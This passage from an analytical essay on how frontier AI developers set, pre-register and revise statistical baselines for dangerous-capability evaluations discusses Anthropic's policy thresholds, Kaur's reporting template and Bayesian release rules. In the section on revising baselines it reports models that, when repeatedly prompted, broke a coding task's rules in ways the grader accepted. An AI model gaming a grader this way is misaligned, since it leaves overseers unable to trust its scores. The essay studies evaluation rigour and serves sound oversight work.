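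A well-funded evaluator can afford this many runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full-length run on its simulated networks at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 60 runs would cost about $5,100. For the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI estimates $1.19 a run, or about $119 for a hundred runs. AISI nonetheless averaged ten runs per model in most of that comparison. Ten runs are enough to rank models by the average number of attack steps they complete, but too few to estimate precisely how often they complete the whole attack.

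## Fixing the baseline in advance, changing it later, or doing without one

An evaluator who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can often choose the verdict too. Suppose a model makes 50 attempts and its true success rate is 20%, which is also the dangerous rate. If the baseline is fixed at 20% beforehand, the model has a 4.8% chance of passing. If the evaluator can switch to 30% whenever that would let the model pass, the chance rises to 44%. A reader who sees only a 30% baseline and nine successes in 50 attempts can't tell that the evaluator switched.

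### What to write down before the first trial

The remedy is to write down and date the whole test before it starts. Medical researchers call this pre-registration, and Kaur traces it to drug disasters such as thalidomide. The table shows what such a record might contain for the insider at a critical infrastructure site.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An insider who can program uses the model to attack the employer's network, and gets one attempt before someone notices |
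| Trial | One request for the attack code, from a fresh start, with a budget of $50 |
| Elicitation | The developer's best prompts and tools, with safeguards switched off |
| Success rule | The code spreads to a second computer without setting off standard security software; a run that exploits a bug in the test counts as a success |
| Baseline, p0 | 10%: the policy tolerates a 20% chance of a successful attack, halved in case attackers have better elicitation |
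| Planning rate, p1 | 2%, from pilot runs that do not count towards the result |
| Error rates | 5% risk of false clearance, 88% power |
| Stopping rule | Run all 61 trials before counting successes; replace only runs that a hardware fault cuts short |
| Action | 0 to 2 successes: keep the current safeguards. 3 to 10: apply stronger ones. 11 or more: apply stronger ones and test for the next capability threshold |

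Changing almost any row, such as the one for elicitation, can reverse the verdict even if the 10% stays the same. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy, it found that some evaluations had omitted basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had led it to underestimate its models substantially. A written entry for elicitation would have let a reviewer object to the omissions before the test.

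Anthropic registered its criteria before one trial of Claude Opus 4.5, in which experts with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Either a mean score more than twice the control group's or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of a possible 18 would count as an important signal. Anthropic reported 1.97 times the control score and 5.8 critical errors. The control group's mean works out to about 0.339, and a mean of 0.334 would have brought the ratio to two. Because Anthropic set the twofold line in advance, it can't have picked it to fit the result, but 1.97 still isn't meaningfully different from 2.

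In October 2024 Anthropic stopped naming its evaluations in advance in its policy, explaining that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change often. Those are good reasons not to write a test into a policy that has to last for years, but they give little reason not to write the test down a week before it runs.

### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for reporting that a test found no harmful outputs. Seven of them bear on the baseline.

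| Field | Bearing on the baseline |
|---|---|
| Harm category and its threat model | The reasons for p0 belong here |
| Trial unit | p0 must be a rate per prompt, per campaign or per replication to match |
| Minimum detectable effect, fixed beforehand | The gap between p0 and p1 |
| Elicitation rate on a reference model that has the capability | Helps to set the margin between the rate of concern and p0 |
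| Evidentiary threshold | How strongly the results must count against danger |
| Claim licensed | The strongest claim that this many trials can support at the chosen rate |
| Position relative to the boundary | Whether the rate that matters is too low for any affordable test |

In the last field, a developer that suspects such a low rate would say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

The template has no row for p0, the success rule, the stopping rule or the action that follows. It is mainly for reporting results, and a developer could fill in most of it after the test. Kaur separately recommends registering harm categories, target rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria before deployment decisions. That deadline is too late to protect the baseline, because by then the developer may have seen the scores.

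### The dispute over Anthropic's autonomy threshold

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a number but left room for argument about what it triggered. Under one passage, a model needed the next level of safeguards if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, defined as a 50% aggregate success rate on tasks in an appendix. The appendix listed five tasks but called them examples and placeholders that would almost certainly change. In 2024, Anthropic's evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus described passing half of the five tasks as a "yellow line", which sounds like an early warning.

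Critics thought this weakened the threshold. On their reading, the policy required stronger safeguards for any model that passed half the tasks, whereas a yellow line let Anthropic decide afterwards that such a model was safe. They argued that Anthropic could make that change only by amending the policy. Claude 3 Opus had not crossed the line, so their complaint was about how Anthropic would treat a later model that did.

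A member of Anthropic's staff who had worked on the policy replied that the difference was only in terminology. Inside the company, a yellow line was the score above which an evaluation could no longer rule out the dangerous capability, and the next safeguards were due at that point. One critic answered that the 2023 text did not allow for judgement once a model reached 50%.

Another reader went back to the wording and concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy but had chosen a poor early warning. The binding threshold was 50% on the whole class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and the five tasks were only a sample from that class. The warning threshold was no lower than the binding one. A model that can pass 60% of such tasks has a 32% chance of passing two or fewer of the five and triggering no warning. The lenient scoring rule, which counted a task as passed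 if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, may have partly offset this.

The critic then apologised and withdrew the claim that the policy had committed Anthropic to the stricter reading, but still called the policy ambiguous. Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks with what it considered a stronger test, and it acknowledged that the old policy "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update."

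The second version of the policy, in October 2024, settled the matter by openly downgrading the autonomy level to a "checkpoint" that prompts further evaluation. Anthropic no longer believed that a model at that level needed the stronger safeguards. The 2023 policy could have avoided most of the argument by stating what Anthropic would do at 50% and whether it could replace the tasks without an amendment.

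### Revising a baseline and moving it

Developers need to be able to correct a baseline, but not because a model has crossed it. A revision is legitimate if the reason for it would be equally good whether the model scored above or below the baseline. Legitimate reasons include new evidence about how often attackers can try and the discovery that the solutions were in the training data.

Outsiders can't see why a developer changed its baseline after a test, so the developer should handle the change in a way they can check. It should publish the verdict under the old baseline and act on that verdict for the model already tested, then use the new baseline for later models. It should also recalculate earlier results under the new baseline, so that readers can see which verdicts the change would reverse. But if the developer learns that the old baseline was too high, it should apply the correction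 at once, since waiting could leave a dangerous model cleared.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a revision that passes this test. Anthropic dropped two variants of a code-optimisation task that forbade certain shortcuts. Its test software repeatedly prompted the models to consider whether they could do more, which often led them to break the rules in ways that the grader accepted. This made the scores unreliable, whether they were above or below the threshold. Anthropic kept the unrestricted version, on which the model exceeded the threshold, so dropping the variants did not hide that result.

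A revision from July 2026 is harder to judge. Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research. The threshold no longer counts as crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is constant or slowing. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That argument doesn't depend on any model's score, and Anthropic published it along with the change. But this was the second rewording in just over three months, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." To judge the change, readers would need to know whether any current model had crossed the threshold as previously worded.

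### A saturated test and a score of 0.604

When Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the 20% line on the deduplication task, Anthropic declared the task saturated but did not move the line. Retiring a test because models pass it can still have the same effect as moving the line. If a developer drops each test that a model passes, only the tests it fails will remain, and the next report will look reassuring whatever the model can do.

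By November 2025, Anthropic listed only one evaluation for this checkpoint, the set of difficult software problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45, two short of the 23 needed to exceed 50%. Anthropic described this as just below the threshold for saturation, so it might have treated a higher score as a reason to retire the test instead of as evidence that the model had the ability. The difference mattered little here because the main consequence of reaching the checkpoint was a security standard that Anthropic already applied to the model. Where more is at stake, the developer should record the ability as not ruled out until a harder test rules it out.

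The other case is Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.604 on the internal suite of AI research tasks, just above the 0.6 line for ruling out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Under Anthropic's rule, a score above the line required closer scrutiny. Anthropic reported that the model had crossed the line, examined other evidence before ruling the ability out, and kept the line at 0.6.

The closer scrutiny, which had looser rules, relied partly on the survey of 18 heavy users. Anthropic's criteria were that fewer than half should think the model could replace a junior researcher and that the median estimate of the productivity gain should be below threefold. The answers met both criteria, with a median estimate of twofold (a 100% improvement). The mean was 3.2-fold (a 220% improvement), so the result would have exceeded a threefold limit on the mean. Anthropic calls the survey a new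 evaluation whose thresholds are likely to change, and does not say that it set them before it had the answers.

Anthropic also counted in the model's favour that it had barely reached the benchmark lines. But a score of 0.596 would have been just as close to 0.6, and under the rule it would have ruled out the ability. Even with a standard error of only 0.01, a model with a true average of 0.604 would score below 0.6 in 34% of repeated tests. A developer that gives less weight to a score just above the line should do the same for a score just below it.

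Anthropic then made the threshold matter less. Under its policy at the time, a model that could replace an entry-level researcher needed the security standard already in place and a written case that it would not cause unacceptable harm by pursuing its own goals. Anthropic did not write a full case for Opus 4.5, but promised a report of this kind for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not it crossed the threshold. A commitment like this removes the reason to argue over a difference of 0.004, because the safeguard applies regardless of the score. Anthropic published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

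### Reporting an interval or weighing the odds

A single baseline turns weak evidence into a sharp verdict, and near misses such as 1.97 and 0.604 are a reason to do without one. An evaluator could publish the confidence interval, whose ends are the tipping baselines, and leave the judgement to whoever decides on release. Readers with different views of the attacker could then apply their own baselines, and nobody would have to treat 9.9% as safe and 10.1% as dangerous.

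If a report gives only an interval, someone still has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. With three successes in ten attempts and an interval from 8.7% to 60.7%, a cautious official and an eager developer can cite the same result for opposite conclusions. If the developer decides, it will use its own baseline, perhaps unstated and chosen after seeing the score. Intervals work best when the person who decides is independent of the developer or has already announced a baseline.

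An interval also leaves out how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur gives a rule that includes both. Let O0 be the prior odds that the model is dangerous. Let L be the loss ratio, which is the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. The results multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio Λ, the probability of those results from a dangerous model divided by their probability from an acceptable one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if the updated odds, O0 × Λ, are at most 1/L, so the results must satisfy

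Λ ≤ 1 / (L × O0)

If a dangerous model succeeds in 10% of trials and an acceptable one in 2%, each failure multiplies the odds that the tested model is dangerous by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. The table shows how many failures, with no successes, would justify release.

| Prior probability that the model is dangerous | Loss ratio 10 | Loss ratio 100 | Loss ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 29 | 56 |
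| 50% | 28 | 55 | 82 |
| 90% | 53 | 80 | 107 |

The shortest rule-out test at a 10% baseline takes 29 failures, whatever the stakes. In this example, 29 failures divide the odds that the model is dangerous by about 12. If the model was as likely to be dangerous as not before the test, releasing it is justified only if a dangerous release is no more than about 12 times as bad as a needless delay. It is hard to accept that the ratio is so low when the capability is building a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

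Kaur's rule replaces the conventional 5% significance level but keeps the baseline, because the 10% success rate assigned to a dangerous model serves as p0. If the two rates were 1% and 0.2%, the 55 failures in the middle of the table would rise to 573.

An evaluator can avoid choosing two rates by spreading the prior over every possible rate and assuming that expected harm rises in proportion to the rate. The model is then worth releasing if its average rate, after updating on the results, is below a break-even rate. This is more realistic than assuming that harm jumps suddenly at 10%, but someone still has to choose the break-even rate, and the prior can matter a lot. After ten failures, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average of 8.3%. A prior with an average of 10% but most of its weight near zero can give 0.9%.

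The prior and the loss ratio are as easy to adjust after the test as p0 is. At a loss ratio of 100, lowering the prior probability from 50% to 10% reduces the required number of failures from 55 to 29. Both inputs therefore belong in the written record, and Kaur's template includes them.

### Replacing the line with an overall assessment

Anthropic moved further away from fixed capability thresholds in February 2026. It had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and studies that might have resolved the ambiguity took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Each report describes the threats, evidence and safeguards, assesses the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify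 it.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes such an argument. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. This format can account for monitoring and security, which a success rate leaves out. But a reader can't calculate a tipping baseline for claims worded as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely".

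In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe another reason for the change. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. An overall assessment lets the company admit that a risk is high without triggering a pause. The drawback, in their view, is that a report that admits to an unacceptable risk while defending the release will alarm people less than a pause would.

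Critics reply that without a fixed line nothing binds the developer. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic decides what counts as a strong argument and can rewrite the policy at any time. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, points out in *responsible scaling policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. He accepts that people could easily have thought the commitments were binding.

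Williams and Freund conclude that it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments the company would not follow. They still object that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", since the policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted it significantly. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, the power to request outside review and approve the reviewers.

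Because Anthropic had set a limit in advance, outsiders learned that the model had crossed it and could examine Anthropic's reasons for clearing the model anyway. A fixed limit doesn't solve the problem of self-grading, though, because Anthropic also judged for itself what the 0.604 meant. The 2026 policy doesn't require Anthropic to set such limits.

A developer could combine the two approaches by registering a p0 for each test and setting a modest, automatic consequence if a model crosses it, such as publishing the counts and sending the reasoning to an outside reviewer. The release decision would still rest on the full assessment. Because the consequence would be small, the developer would have less reason to deny that a model had crossed p0.
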